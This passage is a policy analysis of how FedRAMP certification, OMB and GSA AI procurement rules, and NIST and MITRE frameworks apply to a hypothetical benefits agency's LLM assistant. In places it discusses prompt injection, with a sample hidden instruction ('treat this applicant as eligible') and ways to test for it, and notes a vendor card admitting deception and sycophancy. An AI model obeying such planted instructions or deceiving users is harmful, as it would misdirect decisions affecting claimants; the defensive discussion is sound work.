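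FedRAMP opened 20x to Class A applicants on August 3, 2026, and to Class B and C applicants on August 31. It will stop taking new Rev5 applications on June 11, 2027. Class D, the top class, is still unavailable under 20x, although FedRAMP proposed requirements for a pilot in October 2026. If 20x is not open to Class D applicants by the time Rev5 applications close, new services will have no way to enter that class.

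For Classes B, C and D, the provider must submit an assessment that a FedRAMP-recognized independent assessor finished within the previous three months. A Class A applicant must address seven of the indicators and can rely on an outside audit from the past year. One example is a SOC 2 Type II report, which is a standard commercial audit of how a company's controls worked over a period of time.

FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) explains how assessors check Class C services. They must cover every indicator at least once a year, checking that each safeguard exists and then that it works. With a firewall, for example, the provider shows that the blocking rules are in place and then that traffic is being blocked. Assessors must examine the system itself, including code where appropriate, and not just documents or screenshots. They may advise the companies they assess,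 unless the advice is likely to compromise their objectivity. FedRAMP can carry out an assessment itself, but it calls this "extremely rare".

These checks are demanding, but they mostly cover the computers that run the model. An assessor would learn almost nothing from them about what the model writes.

### What the Key Security Indicators measure

FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) contains 46 indicators in ten groups:

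| Group | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity education | 1 |
| Change management | 4 |
| Cloud native architecture | 8 |
| Identity and access management | 6 |
| Incident response | 3 |
| Monitoring, logging and auditing | 5 |
| Policy and inventory | 5 |
| Recovery planning | 4 |
| Supply chain risk | 2 |
| Service configuration | 8 |

All 46 apply at Class C and five are optional at Class B, according to Anecdotes, a compliance software company. Three of them give a sense of the whole list:

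- **Adopting Passwordless Methods:** people sign in without a password where feasible, for example with a physical security key. Otherwise they use a strong password and a second factor that a fake login page cannot capture.
- **Validating Throughout Deployment:** when the provider changes the service, automated tests check the change as it goes live.
- **Removing Unwanted Data:** the provider promptly deletes an agency's data on request, from backups too if appropriate. If a caseworker pasted a claimant's medical file into the assistant by mistake, the agency could have it removed from the vendor's logs. This is one of the five optional indicators.

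None of the 46 assesses how accurate a model's answers are, how often it fabricates them, whether it produces harmful output or how well it resists prompt injection, though a few come close.

Validating Throughout Deployment is the indicator that best fits accuracy testing. A provider could include a set of factual questions in its automated tests and rerun them whenever it changed the model. But FedRAMP does not specify what the tests must check, and the SP 800-53 controls it links to this indicator mostly deal with managing changes and fixing flaws. A provider could plausibly satisfy the indicator by testing only whether logins and encryption still worked after a change.

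The control that comes closest to addressing prompt injection is SI-10, which FedRAMP links to three of the indicators. SI-10 covers input validation, which means checking that input has the expected form, such as a date in a date field. This works badly against an instruction hidden in a claimant's letter, because "treat this applicant as eligible" is well-formed English. Another indicator covers protection against denial-of-service attacks "and other unwanted activity". Its linked controls deal with matters such as flooding attacks and spam, though the quoted phrase could be read broadly enough to include prompt injection. The indicators on access limits could reduce the damage from a successful injection but would not make one less likely.

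FedRAMP's incident rules have the same limits. Davis Wright Tremaine quotes the definition of a reportable incident as one that affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. The deadline for a first report ranges from 15 minutes, for serious incidents in Class D services, to one business day. If the vendor's model began generating false reporting deadlines for claimants, the vendor would not have to report it, because the agency's stored data would be intact.

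The omissions are understandable because FedRAMP uses the same indicators for file storage, payroll software and chatbots, so the indicators cover what those products have in common.

### How FedRAMP chose AI products to speed up

In August 2025, the Chief Information Officers Council, which brings together agencies' technology chiefs, urgently asked FedRAMP to prioritize AI services. FedRAMP (2025) responded with five criteria for conversational AI that federal workers would use routinely. A service had to meet all of them:

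1. **Business features.** It offers single sign-on, automatic creation and removal of user accounts, access by role, and real-time analytics.
2. **Data separation.** The provider guarantees to separate and protect data. Any model information that comes from training on a customer's data stays in that customer's environment unless the customer agrees otherwise.
3. **Demand.** At least five of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act want the service, or the CIO Council specifically recommends it.
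4. **Purchasing.** Agencies can buy it through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a set of government-wide contracts.
5. **Speed.** The provider can meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance.

None of the five criteria concerns the model's behavior. The data criterion mentions the model, but it governs only where information goes. Demand might reflect quality indirectly, since agencies would presumably lose interest in a chatbot that was usually wrong, but they might also want a product because it is famous.

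FedRAMP used these criteria only to decide which products to review first. Whether a product passed depended on the security requirements, which do not test the model's behavior either.

FedRAMP added ChatGPT to its priority list on September 2, 2025. FedScoop's *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use* reported that OpenAI was the first company to receive this priority, which in effect meant it no longer needed a sponsor. OpenAI had earlier approached its first enterprise customer, the US Agency for International Development, about helping with the FedRAMP process.

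### Which AI products have a certification

| Product | Certification | Status, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform | 20x pilot, Class C | Certified |
| Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform | 20x, Class C | Certified |
| Gemini for Government | 20x pilot, Class B | Certified |
| Gemini for Government, within Google Cloud | Rev5, Class D | Certified |
| Claude for Government | High, now Class D | Authorized, according to Anthropic |
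| Anthropic's 20x application | 20x, class not stated | Not yet certified |

OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API platform, which lets other software call the models, had reached the 20x Moderate level. It noted that use was still subject to each agency's policies and authorization decisions. In late November, FedRAMP listed the product as a Class C pilot certification with one agency authorization. The listing gives January 9 as the date of its certified status, which probably marks an earlier step because it precedes the Moderate announcement. The pilot label means a product earned certification before the Consolidated Rules came out.

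On November 3, Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* that Perplexity, an AI search company, had received the first full 20x Class C certification. The certified product had held Class B since February 1, according to FedRAMP's *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform*. The cybersecurity firm 360 Advanced (2026) was the independent assessor. The listing showed three agency authorizations, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026).

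Gemini for Government is covered by two FedRAMP certifications, so an agency has to check which one applies to the version it would use. Google Cloud's *FedRAMP overview* lists a 20x Class B certification, held since January 21, 2026, and coverage under Google Cloud's Rev5 Class D certification. FedRAMP's *Gemini for Government* reports two agency authorizations for the Class B version, which FedRAMP itself assessed. According to Google Cloud's setup instructions, that version is for publicly releasable information with minimal sensitivity, so the benefits agency would need the Class D arrangement for questions about claimants' incomes.

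In July 2026, Anthropic described Claude for Government as authorized at FedRAMP's High level, and also offered its models through Amazon's and Google's government clouds. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* covers access through Amazon, where the agency relies on Amazon's security certification. Anthropic also has a FedRAMP 20x application under way. In late November, FedRAMP listed it as still in initial implementation, with no agency authorizations.

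Anthropic's answer to whether Claude's models themselves have FedRAMP authorization is that "AI models are software components, not cloud services". The same model can therefore be part of several certified services, and a provider can add a new model to a service that is already certified, subject to FedRAMP's rules on notifying agencies of changes. Anthropic updates Claude for Government with its latest commercial models, so an agency that approved the service in spring might be using a different model by autumn under the same certification.

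The certified product may also differ from the one staff tried. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* explains that the government version includes the company's flagship models but lacks some features. Its web search uses stored copies of pages, which may be older than the live ones. Software that calls the models must send its requests to a separate government address. If the benefits agency tested the commercial version with live search and then bought the FedRAMP version, some of its test results would not apply to the version it bought.

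### The presumption of adequacy

In 2022, Congress required agencies to presume that the security assessment and materials in a FedRAMP package are adequate for use in their own ATOs (44 U.S.C. 3613). The benefits agency can, for instance, accept the assessor's finding that the vendor encrypts stored data without repeating the test. An agency that finds a package wholly or substantially deficient must document its reasons.

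The presumption has two limits. Agencies remain responsible under FISMA for the security of any cloud service they use, and an agency head can still find "a demonstrable need for additional security requirements" for a particular control.

The statute refers to extra security requirements, but FedRAMP's own rule for agencies also restricts requests for information. Agencies must not require information or materials from a certified service beyond what FedRAMP requires, unless the agency head or an authorized delegate finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. Without the same finding, they also cannot insist that a vendor use Rev5 instead of 20x, or the reverse. They may still ask general questions or seek clarification about the certification data. Once an agency starts asking the vendor about the model, it matters whether the rule blocks a request for the model's test results.

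The presumption covers an assessment of security controls. It gives an authorizing official no reason to presume the model is accurate, because nobody assessed accuracy for the package.

The paperwork favors accepting the package as it is, because an official who wants more must persuade the agency head or a delegate, establish the need and notify FedRAMP. FedRAMP's *Federal Agencies* warns that officials who do not follow its processes face audits, and adds that earlier audits faulted agencies for sticking to legacy procedures. A cautious official at the benefits agency could reasonably conclude that asking too many questions was riskier than accepting the package.

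### Faster access and the meaning of the badge

FedRAMP has a strong argument for limiting extra demands. Suppose a full review of a vendor takes 1,000 staff hours and 20 agencies want the product. Separate reviews would take 20,000 hours and mostly cover the same firewalls and logins. A single shared review, plus 100 hours for each agency to check its own setup, would take 3,000 hours. The vendor would also answer one set of questions instead of 20.

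FedRAMP (2025) acknowledged that final authorizations under the old process had been taking more than a year, sometimes nearly two, and that only a little over 350 services had completed it in 13 years. That is about 27 a year. By August 2025, GSA had reported 124 new authorizations in that fiscal year, and it expected FedRAMP 20x to cut the time from months to a few weeks. Delay also creates a security risk if caseworkers who lack an approved assistant start pasting claimants' details into personal chatbot accounts.

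People may mistake a FedRAMP certification for approval of the AI model. FedRAMP's guidance clearly warns agencies against this, calling the programme "a reuse system, not a paperwork substitution" and telling each agency to decide whether the service is acceptable for its mission. Others describe it more loosely. When GSA announced the AI priority, one of its commissioners said FedRAMP reviews were critical to getting "trusted AI tools" deployed. In its release on the Class C certification, which Will quotes, Perplexity stressed its commitment to accuracy and called the certification "another step in that commitment", although the certification did not test accuracy. Even Davis Wright Tremaine's careful summary describes the classes as levels of security, a reading FedRAMP warns against.

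It is easy to imagine an official skipping a test because a product has a certificate, though none of this proves that anyone has. A program manager at the benefits agency, for example, might see that a product is "Class C certified", know that the agency must presume the package adequate, and have a director asking why the assistant isn't live yet.

The agency can guard against this in the ATO, where FedRAMP advises agencies to state the approved use, the information involved, and any restrictions and conditions. The benefits agency could approve only version 1, which drafts answers for staff to check, and record that it relies on the certification only for the vendor's security. A manager who later wanted version 2 to recommend decisions on claims would need a new approval, even though the vendor, the model and the certification were the same.

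## Getting evidence about the model from its vendor

The benefits agency knows how the vendor protects claimants' details, but it has no evidence about the model's answers. Its best chance to get some is before it signs the contract, because a vendor that wants the sale has a reason to answer questions it could ignore afterward.

OMB's general rules for buying AI are in M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, which it issued on the same day as M-25-21. Agencies must stop vendors from training publicly available models on nonpublic government data without explicit consent, and must avoid depending on one supplier. They should also consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds AI features during a contract.

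### What OMB tells agencies to request

Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, added rules specifically for LLMs. Vought, OMB's director, issued the document as M-26-04 on December 11 to carry out an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order has two principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** an LLM must answer factual questions truthfully, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
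- **Ideological neutrality:** an LLM must be a nonpartisan tool. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The truth-seeking principle matters more for version 1. A caseworker who asks about a reporting deadline wants a fact, and a model that guesses when the manual doesn't cover the question arguably violates the principle. But OMB sets no acceptable error rate, so vendors could claim to comply whether their models are wrong once in 100 answers or once in ten.

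Every solicitation for an LLM must request four things:

1. **An acceptable use policy.** The developer usually writes this to distinguish appropriate uses of the product from inappropriate ones.
2. **A model, system or data card.** This is the developer's summary, which often covers the training process, known risks, and scores on benchmarks (standard tests). OMB notes that vendors rarely produce all three types.
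3. **User resources.** Tutorials and developer guides are typical.
4. **A feedback channel.** Users need a way, such as an inbox, to tell the vendor about answers that violate the principles.

The first item is easy to skim but deserves careful reading. If the developer advises against using its model to decide benefits claims, the agency has a problem with version 2 before anyone tests it.

An agency can ask for more if its planned use calls for it, but OMB wants the extra requests to focus on the two principles. The benefits agency could make good use of several:

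| Further evidence | What the benefits agency could learn |
|---|---|
| Training and setup, including standing instructions, content filters and work done abroad | What the vendor tells the model to do when sources conflict |
| Evaluations, including bias tests and accuracy on clear and ambiguous questions | How far accuracy falls on ambiguous questions, or in Spanish |
| Customer controls, such as extra instructions and source citations | Whether each draft can cite a page of the manual |
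| Changes made by a vendor that did not develop the model | Whether the product differs from the one in the developer's card |

In M-26-04, OMB says agencies "should avoid" compelling vendors to disclose sensitive technical data, such as model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), "where practicable". This is weaker than a ban, though people sometimes describe it as one. The benefits agency would lose little by complying, because it could not determine the model's error rate by inspecting the weights.

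Resellers are a bigger obstacle. Agencies often buy LLMs through an intermediary or as part of a larger software product, and OMB concedes that the information they can get then depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate. It tells agencies to take this into account but still requires them to request information about models inside other products. A reseller might have nothing to give the benefits agency beyond what the developer has put on its website.

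The rules in OMB memo M-26-04 cover solicitations issued after December 11, 2025. Agencies should add the terms to older contracts where practicable, and at the latest before they use an option to extend. OMB also advises agencies to make the terms material to payment, so they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo expires on December 11, 2027 unless OMB's director extends it, but terms in a signed contract would normally last as long as the contract.

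### GSA's contract clause

GSA has put some of these ideas into a contract clause, GSAR 552.239-7001. The clause is a class deviation, a change to GSA's buying rules that applies before formal rulemaking. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), contracting officers could use the clause as soon as GSA issued it, and it took effect on October 19. They can also add it to existing contracts.

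*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause applies when the government buys a product in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data. GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule in a November update, so the benefits agency would probably get these terms by buying through the Schedule. If it bought directly from the vendor, it would have to write similar terms itself.

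A contractor's main duties concerning the model are:

- **Documents:** on request, it supplies documentation and testing methods related to the unbiased AI principles.
- **Changes:** it reports, within seven calendar days, any material change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards, or makes answers less truthful or the system perform worse.
- **Violations:** it reports a material violation of the clause within 72 hours.
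- **Testing:** it accepts the government's right to run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors the government chooses.

*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post for private buyers, describes the terms in more detail. The government can run its benchmarks on the system as the contractor has deployed and configured it for users, and the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools. This is much better than a demonstration on another copy of the model. Because the government chooses the factors, the benefits agency can apparently test answers against its own manual.

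Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to offer the new one alongside the old for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. When another company controls the model's retirement, the contractor must pass on that company's notice within five business days. For systems that take actions, as version 3 would, the contractor must also supply a summary of recorded intermediate steps and the sources the system retrieved. GSA adds that this is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

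"Reasonable efforts" and "best efforts" are open to interpretation, and Zava points out that the seven-day notice period starts only when the contractor identifies the change. If the vendor alters the model and takes six weeks to notice that its answers have become less truthful, the agency might not hear about it until the end of the seventh week, after caseworkers have asked roughly 350,000 questions.

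### What changed after public comment

The terms of use in GSA's first draft, from March 2026, alarmed vendors much more than its paperwork did. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) describes an irrevocable license for the government to use a system for "any lawful" purpose. The draft also barred systems from refusing requests because of a vendor's own discretionary policies, which raised much the same issue as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. That ban would also have weakened the evidence vendors provide, because a developer's card usually describes a model with the developer's safeguards in place.

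GSA narrowed that license in its June draft and exempted trade secrets from the documentation requirements, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). In the second round of comments that followed, PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the narrower license. It also asked for a phased start and for relief for developers of open-weight models, which are released with their weights but without their training data and code.

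The final clause exempts contractors' internal use of AI unless a contracting officer decides otherwise. Subcontractors have duties only if they handle government data. The foreign-control requirements apply to makers of open-weight models but not to makers of fully open ones. GSA also dropped its ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" in a model, and now asks contractors to make reasonable efforts to prioritize accuracy and have the model admit uncertainty. The final clause lets the government suspend use of an LLM at any time, whereas the June draft would have let it do so until the contractor fixed performance problems.

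Most of the reactions in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) were relieved. The title quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, who thought the changes reflected how unworkable the "unbiased AI principles" requirement had been. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology saw a significant improvement, but warned that officials could still use the accuracy wording to push a political agenda on vendors. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, believed parts of the clause could still keep technology companies out of the federal market.

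Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to the government's right to assess models for "unsolicited ideological content", because nobody can be sure what that means. Her complaint is fair. An assessor testing the truthfulness of version 1 can look up the deadline in the manual, but has no similar reference for deciding what counts as ideological.

### Whether FedRAMP's limit blocks these requests

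FedRAMP's limit on extra requests covers anything FedRAMP itself does not require, including a system card. OMB requires agencies to request one, so a program manager could reasonably wonder whether following OMB's rule means breaking FedRAMP's.

A vendor could reasonably argue that FedRAMP's limit on agency requests for information covers evidence about a model's performance. FedRAMP refers to "information or materials" without limiting them to security, and a benchmark score is information about the service. The limit's purpose also supports this reading, because FedRAMP wants to spare vendors from answering separate questionnaires from 20 agencies, and questionnaires about accuracy are as burdensome as those about encryption.

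On the narrower reading, the limit applies only to security material. Congress created the presumption of adequacy for security assessments and wrote an exception for "additional security requirements", so a rule built on that law would naturally be limited to security too. The broad reading also has an absurd result, because agency heads or their delegates would have to make a special finding before buying a certified LLM the way OMB already requires for all LLMs. GSA, which runs FedRAMP, presumably did not think it was breaking FedRAMP's Consolidated Rules when it issued its own clause requiring documents and tests about three months after their release.

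The verbs also differ. OMB orders agencies to "request" the four items, while FedRAMP restricts what they may "require". This difference helps an agency that only asks for a system card, but not one whose contract makes the card a condition of payment.

The narrow reading is better, but prompt injection is an awkward case because it involves both model behavior and security. If the benefits agency demands the vendor's test results on hidden instructions in claimants' letters, it is asking for additional security information under either reading. The agency can use any results in the system card, since OMB told it to request the card, but it should get the agency head's finding before insisting on more.

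For everything else, the contracting officer could put the requests in the solicitation, cite M-26-04, and explain which question about accuracy or neutrality each request is meant to answer. Vendors would then find it harder to dismiss the requests as a second security review.

### What a system card can prove about version 1

Suppose the vendor sends a card reporting that its model answered 98 percent of the questions in a factual benchmark correctly. The program manager cannot conclude from the card that about 200 of the assistant's 10,000 daily answers will be wrong.

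The developer chose the benchmark, the settings, and which results to publish. It may have picked a test that is easier than caseworkers' questions, or a well-known one that its engineers had worked hard to do well on.

The model in the card may also differ from the one the agency buys. For example, OpenAI's government version lacks some features of its commercial one, and Anthropic updates its government product as new models come out. A reseller may have added filters or instructions. The agency should at least compare the exact model name and version in the card with those in the contract, and ask about anything added since.

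The most serious gap is that the developer tested the model without the agency's manual. Version 1 first searches for a passage and then has the model write from it. Suppose the search finds the right passage for 95 percent of questions, the model reads the right passage correctly 98 percent of the time, and a wrong passage always leads to a wrong answer. The share of correct answers is then:

0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931

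That would mean about 690 wrong answers a day instead of 200. Nobody can tell from the card whether the real figure is better or worse than it implies. It could be better because many benchmarks test what a model remembers, while version 1 gives the model the relevant page.

The weaknesses disclosed in a card are more useful to an agency than the strong scores, because a developer has a motive to publish flattering results and very little motive to invent a weakness. If the card reports that the model tends to answer confidently when information is missing, the agency should believe it and test questions that the manual does not settle. Strong scores might help the agency choose between two vendors that report the same tests under the same conditions, but they don't show that either product is accurate enough for letters to claimants.

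### Letting vendors grade themselves

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, published by the legal analysis site Lawfare, criticized M-26-04 for relying on vendors to evaluate their own products. OMB set no minimum level of detail for the cards, so vendors can answer with generalities. xAI initially released its Grok 4 model without a card. In the card it published later, xAI acknowledged deception, sycophancy and political bias but gave no meaningful detail about how it was addressing them. The card for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias".

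Hickok wants independent evaluation, and notes that M-25-22 requires it for AI purchases while M-26-04 never mentions it. The omission may matter less than it seems, because OMB wrote M-26-04 to complement M-25-22 and did not repeal it. But an official who follows the list in M-26-04 could easily miss the requirement.

Hickok also complains that user feedback goes to the vendor, which has a conflict of interest. OMB partly dealt with this by requiring agencies to have their own process for users to report answers that violate the principles. Hickok calls the treatment of existing contracts a "massive loophole", though it will shrink as those contracts end. OpenAI's $1 deal was due to run only until August 2026, and xAI's 18-month deal from September 2025 should end around March 2027.

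The claim that LLMs have no mechanism for determining what is factual is less convincing. People can check a model's answers about a written manual and count the errors, regardless of what happens inside the model.

Most agencies cannot evaluate a model alone, which is the practical objection to Hickok's position. The benefits agency may have only a handful of people who could design a test of deception or political bias. It has no access to the model's training, and a dozen other agencies would be repeating the same work. Hickok reports that even USAi, the government's shared AI platform, has no guardrails beyond those of the model providers. Still, the more than 20 public procurement professionals Hickok interviewed agreed that evaluations should be independent, so the people who would have to manage the extra work seem to want independent evaluations.

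Both sides are partly right, because they are mostly talking about different tests. A small agency has to rely on developers, outside specialists or government-run evaluations to find out whether a model is politically biased or prone to deceive. But a few experienced caseworkers can check 300 answers against the benefits manual, given some time, and the vendor could not do this well because it doesn't know the manual.

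If the developer has hired an outside auditor to examine its internal controls, the agency could ask for the audit report in its solicitation and require it in the contract. The auditor would have no reason to check answers about benefit deadlines, but the findings could help the agency decide how much to trust a system card, especially if the auditor had checked how the developer ran its tests.

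## Turning language-model failures into security controls

A system card may include a warning that a model sometimes states false information with confidence. The benefits agency's security assessor cannot do much with that warning, because it gives no standard for passing or failing the system. Somebody first has to work out where the problem could appear in version 1, choose a safeguard, and decide what would show that the safeguard works. NIST and the nonprofit research organization MITRE have both published material to help with this, though it is more useful for leaks than for wrong answers.

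### From a risk to a check

NIST's voluntary AI RMF divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** the agency decides who is responsible for AI risks and how much risk it will tolerate.
- **Map:** staff describe the use, the people it affects and what could go wrong.
- **Measure:** they test for those problems and track the results.
- **Manage:** they decide which risks to reduce, accept or avoid, and act on those decisions.

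The AI RMF covers every kind of AI. In July 2024, NIST added a companion for generative AI, NIST AI 600-1, usually called the Generative AI Profile. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE-AI*, MITRE's framework for securing systems that contain AI, reproduce its twelve risks, which are roughly as follows:

1. **Weapons information:** easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
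2. **Confabulation:** false content that the model states confidently, often called hallucination.
3. **Dangerous, violent or hateful content:** including encouragement of self-harm or crime.
4. **Data privacy:** leaks or misuse of personal information.
5. **Environmental impacts:** the effects of heavy computing.
6. **Harmful bias or homogenization:** worse results for some groups or languages, or output that is too uniform.
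7. **Human-AI configuration:** people trusting a system too much, avoiding it without good reason or becoming attached to it.
8. **Information integrity:** content that blurs fact and opinion, including disinformation on a large scale.
9. **Information security:** easier hacking for people who use AI, and new ways to attack systems that contain it.
10. **Intellectual property:** copying of protected work or exposure of trade secrets.
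11. **Obscene, degrading or abusive content:** including sexual images of children.
12. **Value chain and component integration:** outside data and components whose origins nobody can trace.

The profile's list of twelve risks may change. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. Those subjects overlap with at least three of the risks, so an agency that bases its tests on the profile should record which edition it used.

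The benefits agency can dismiss several risks quickly, since an assistant that answers questions about a policy manual is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. Confabulation needs more work. Under Map, staff note that a caseworker may ask something the manual doesn't settle, such as whether a one-day trial shift counts as a new job, and that the model may invent a rule. Under Measure, they put a set of such questions to the assistant and count how often it invents a rule. Under Manage, they have the software withhold any draft that doesn't cite a current page of the manual. Under Govern, they name the person responsible for handling the problem and set the error rate at which the agency would switch the assistant off.

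An assessor can now test the control by giving the software 20 drafts without a valid citation and checking that it withholds all 20. But this test covers only part of the original risk, because a draft can cite page 112 correctly and still misstate the exception on that page. The agency checks whether an answer has a citation instead of whether it is true, largely because citations are easier to check.

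### NIST's control overlays

A control overlay is a published adjustment of the SP 800-53 catalogue for one kind of system. It identifies the controls that matter most, gives advice on applying them, and fills in some of the blanks the catalogue leaves to each agency. *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (Waters, 2025) reports that NIST announced overlays for AI in August 2025 because of concern about generative models, predictive analytics and autonomous agents.

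NIST's current project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five use cases: LLM assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. NIST called the project Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) until October 20, 2026, when it changed the name to comply with the executive order on "Super Intelligence".

NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay in January. It planned to publish the first two volumes as drafts by the end of June and finish the series in 2027. In early December, the outline was still the newest document listed on the project page.

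| Planned volume | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method | Outline only |
| IR 8605A | Predictive AI | Outline with sample controls |
| IR 8605B | Generative AI, including LLM assistants | No public draft |
| IR 8605C | AI developers | No public draft |
| IR 8605D | Single agents and groups of agents | No public draft |

Version 1 needs the generative AI volume, and version 3 needs the one on agents. For now, the benefits agency would have to adapt the outline for predictive AI. One of the outline's two use cases, screening résumés, at least resembles version 2's recommendations on claims.

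NIST assumes that a system has a moderate security rating and that the agency has already implemented the moderate baseline, the catalogue's starting set of controls for that rating. Version 1 fits both assumptions. NIST then matches known attacks on machine learning, drawn from its own taxonomy, to controls that would counter them. This is a sensible way to find security controls, but a list of attacks would not include failures that involve no attacker, such as a model inventing a rule.

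### One overlay entry

The outline's entry for AC-6, the control on least privilege, contains the following:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Control | AC-6, Least Privilege |
| In the moderate baseline? | Yes |
| Stage of the AI's life | Continuous |
| Assumption | The AI system may share the access-control system that the whole organization uses |
| Who and what needs limits | The organization gives users, services, models and pipelines (automated sequences of processing steps) only the access their functions require. This applies to people, to machines such as services and AI agents, and to access to data at every stage |
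| Suggested safeguards | Organizations consider giving training pipelines, the services that run models, and monitoring agents their own identities. Service accounts reach only specific datasets, model files and computing resources |
| Changes over time | NIST expects the access that people and their software need to change during the system's life |
| Related attacks | NISTAML.011 and NISTAML.013, two codes from NIST's attack taxonomy |

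NIST leaves the wording of AC-6 unchanged and adds only this discussion of how to apply it. For version 1, an assessor could use the entry to check that the account searching the manual cannot also open the logs of caseworkers' questions. The advice on separate identities would be harder to enforce because organizations need only "consider" them, so an agency could decide against them and still have followed the advice.

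### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST is also writing a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework describes security outcomes an organization should achieve, such as knowing what equipment it has or recovering from an attack, and lets the organization choose its controls. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the draft profile's three subjects: securing AI systems, using AI for defense, and resisting attacks carried out with AI. The first includes customer service systems, so it would cover something like version 1.

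NIST published the preliminary draft of the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, on December 16, 2025, and took comments until January 30, 2026. It does not appear to have issued a later draft. The profile could help the agency's security chief decide what to work on first, but an assessor would still need specific controls to test.

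### MITRE's SAFE-AI

MITRE published SAFE-AI in April 2025, partly because NIST had not yet issued guidance on securing AI systems. It starts from ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, and connects each threat to SP 800-53 controls. The mapping divides a system into four elements:

- **Environment:** the infrastructure, network, computing and storage.
- **AI platform:** the operating system, the application and the AI software.
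- **AI model:** the program that turns input into output.
- **AI data:** the data used to train and tune the model.

The same control may need a different check for each element. For example, limiting access to the platform means controlling who can change version 1's standing instructions, but the vendor is largely responsible for limiting access to the model. Version 1 reads the policy manual while answering but does not learn from it, so the manual falls outside MITRE's definition of AI data. The agency would probably have to treat the manual as storage in the environment, although it affects the answers more directly than anything else in the environment.

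SAFE-AI changes three of the seven RMF steps: Prepare, Select and Assess. In Prepare, for example, the agency would identify its AI experts and reconsider how much AI risk it can tolerate. MITRE also supplies more than 30 pages of interview questions and answers, which should help an assessor who has examined only conventional software. SAFE-AI treats the other steps, including Monitor, as largely unaffected. That seems optimistic for a hosted model that the vendor can replace.

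SAFE-AI also excludes fairness, equity, explainability and reliability, on the grounds that they are not directly related to security. So although it reproduces NIST's definition of confabulation, it is not meant to address ordinary inaccuracy.

### Four failures in version 1

The closest controls for four possible failures are these:

| Failure | Closest SP 800-53 control | What an assessor would check | What stays uncovered |
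|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant leaks claimants' records | AC-3, Access Enforcement | Whether an ordinary caseworker can open a colleague's questions, and whether the search account can read anything besides the manual | A caseworker with proper access pastes one claimant's details into another's letter |
| A retrieved document contains a prompt injection | SI-10(5), Restrict Inputs to Trusted Sources and Approved Formats | Who can add documents, and whether the software rejects unapproved sources | An approved document contains a hostile instruction in ordinary English |
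| The model fabricates a policy rule | SI-15, Information Output Filtering | Whether the software withholds drafts that cite no current page | The draft cites a real page and misstates it |
| Answers are worse for some groups | SA-15(1), Quality Metrics | Whether the developer defined quality measures and reported results against them | The measures contain no comparison between groups |

The moderate baseline includes AC-3 and the basic version of SI-10, the input validation control. The agency would have to add the other controls itself.

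Leaked records fit security controls best because an assessor can establish who is able to open a log. The assessor can sign in as an ordinary caseworker, try to read a colleague's history and see whether the system blocks the attempt. But if the model changes after exposure to sensitive information, Kressel and colleagues argue, the agency must assume that the information is now part of the model and that someone may be able to extract it. The benefits agency should therefore confirm that the vendor does not train any model on caseworkers' questions.

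Prompt injection is a smaller danger in version 1 than in a system that reads claimants' letters, because outsiders cannot normally edit the manual. But staff may add bulletins from states or contractors to the searchable collection, and one could contain an instruction aimed at the model. An assessor can check for this weakness by putting a harmless instruction in a test document and seeing whether the answers change, though a model that passes several such tests may still follow a different instruction.

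In the January outline, NIST suggests screening a predictive system's input for commands the way software detects SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in ordinary input. This should catch some attacks, but instructions to an LLM don't follow a fixed grammar as database commands do.

SI-15 can help with fabricated rules if the agency treats a citation as part of the expected output. If 100 of the day's 10,000 drafts are wrong and 30 of those don't cite a real page, the filter would withhold those 30. The other 70 would reach caseworkers with genuine citations, which might make their errors more convincing.

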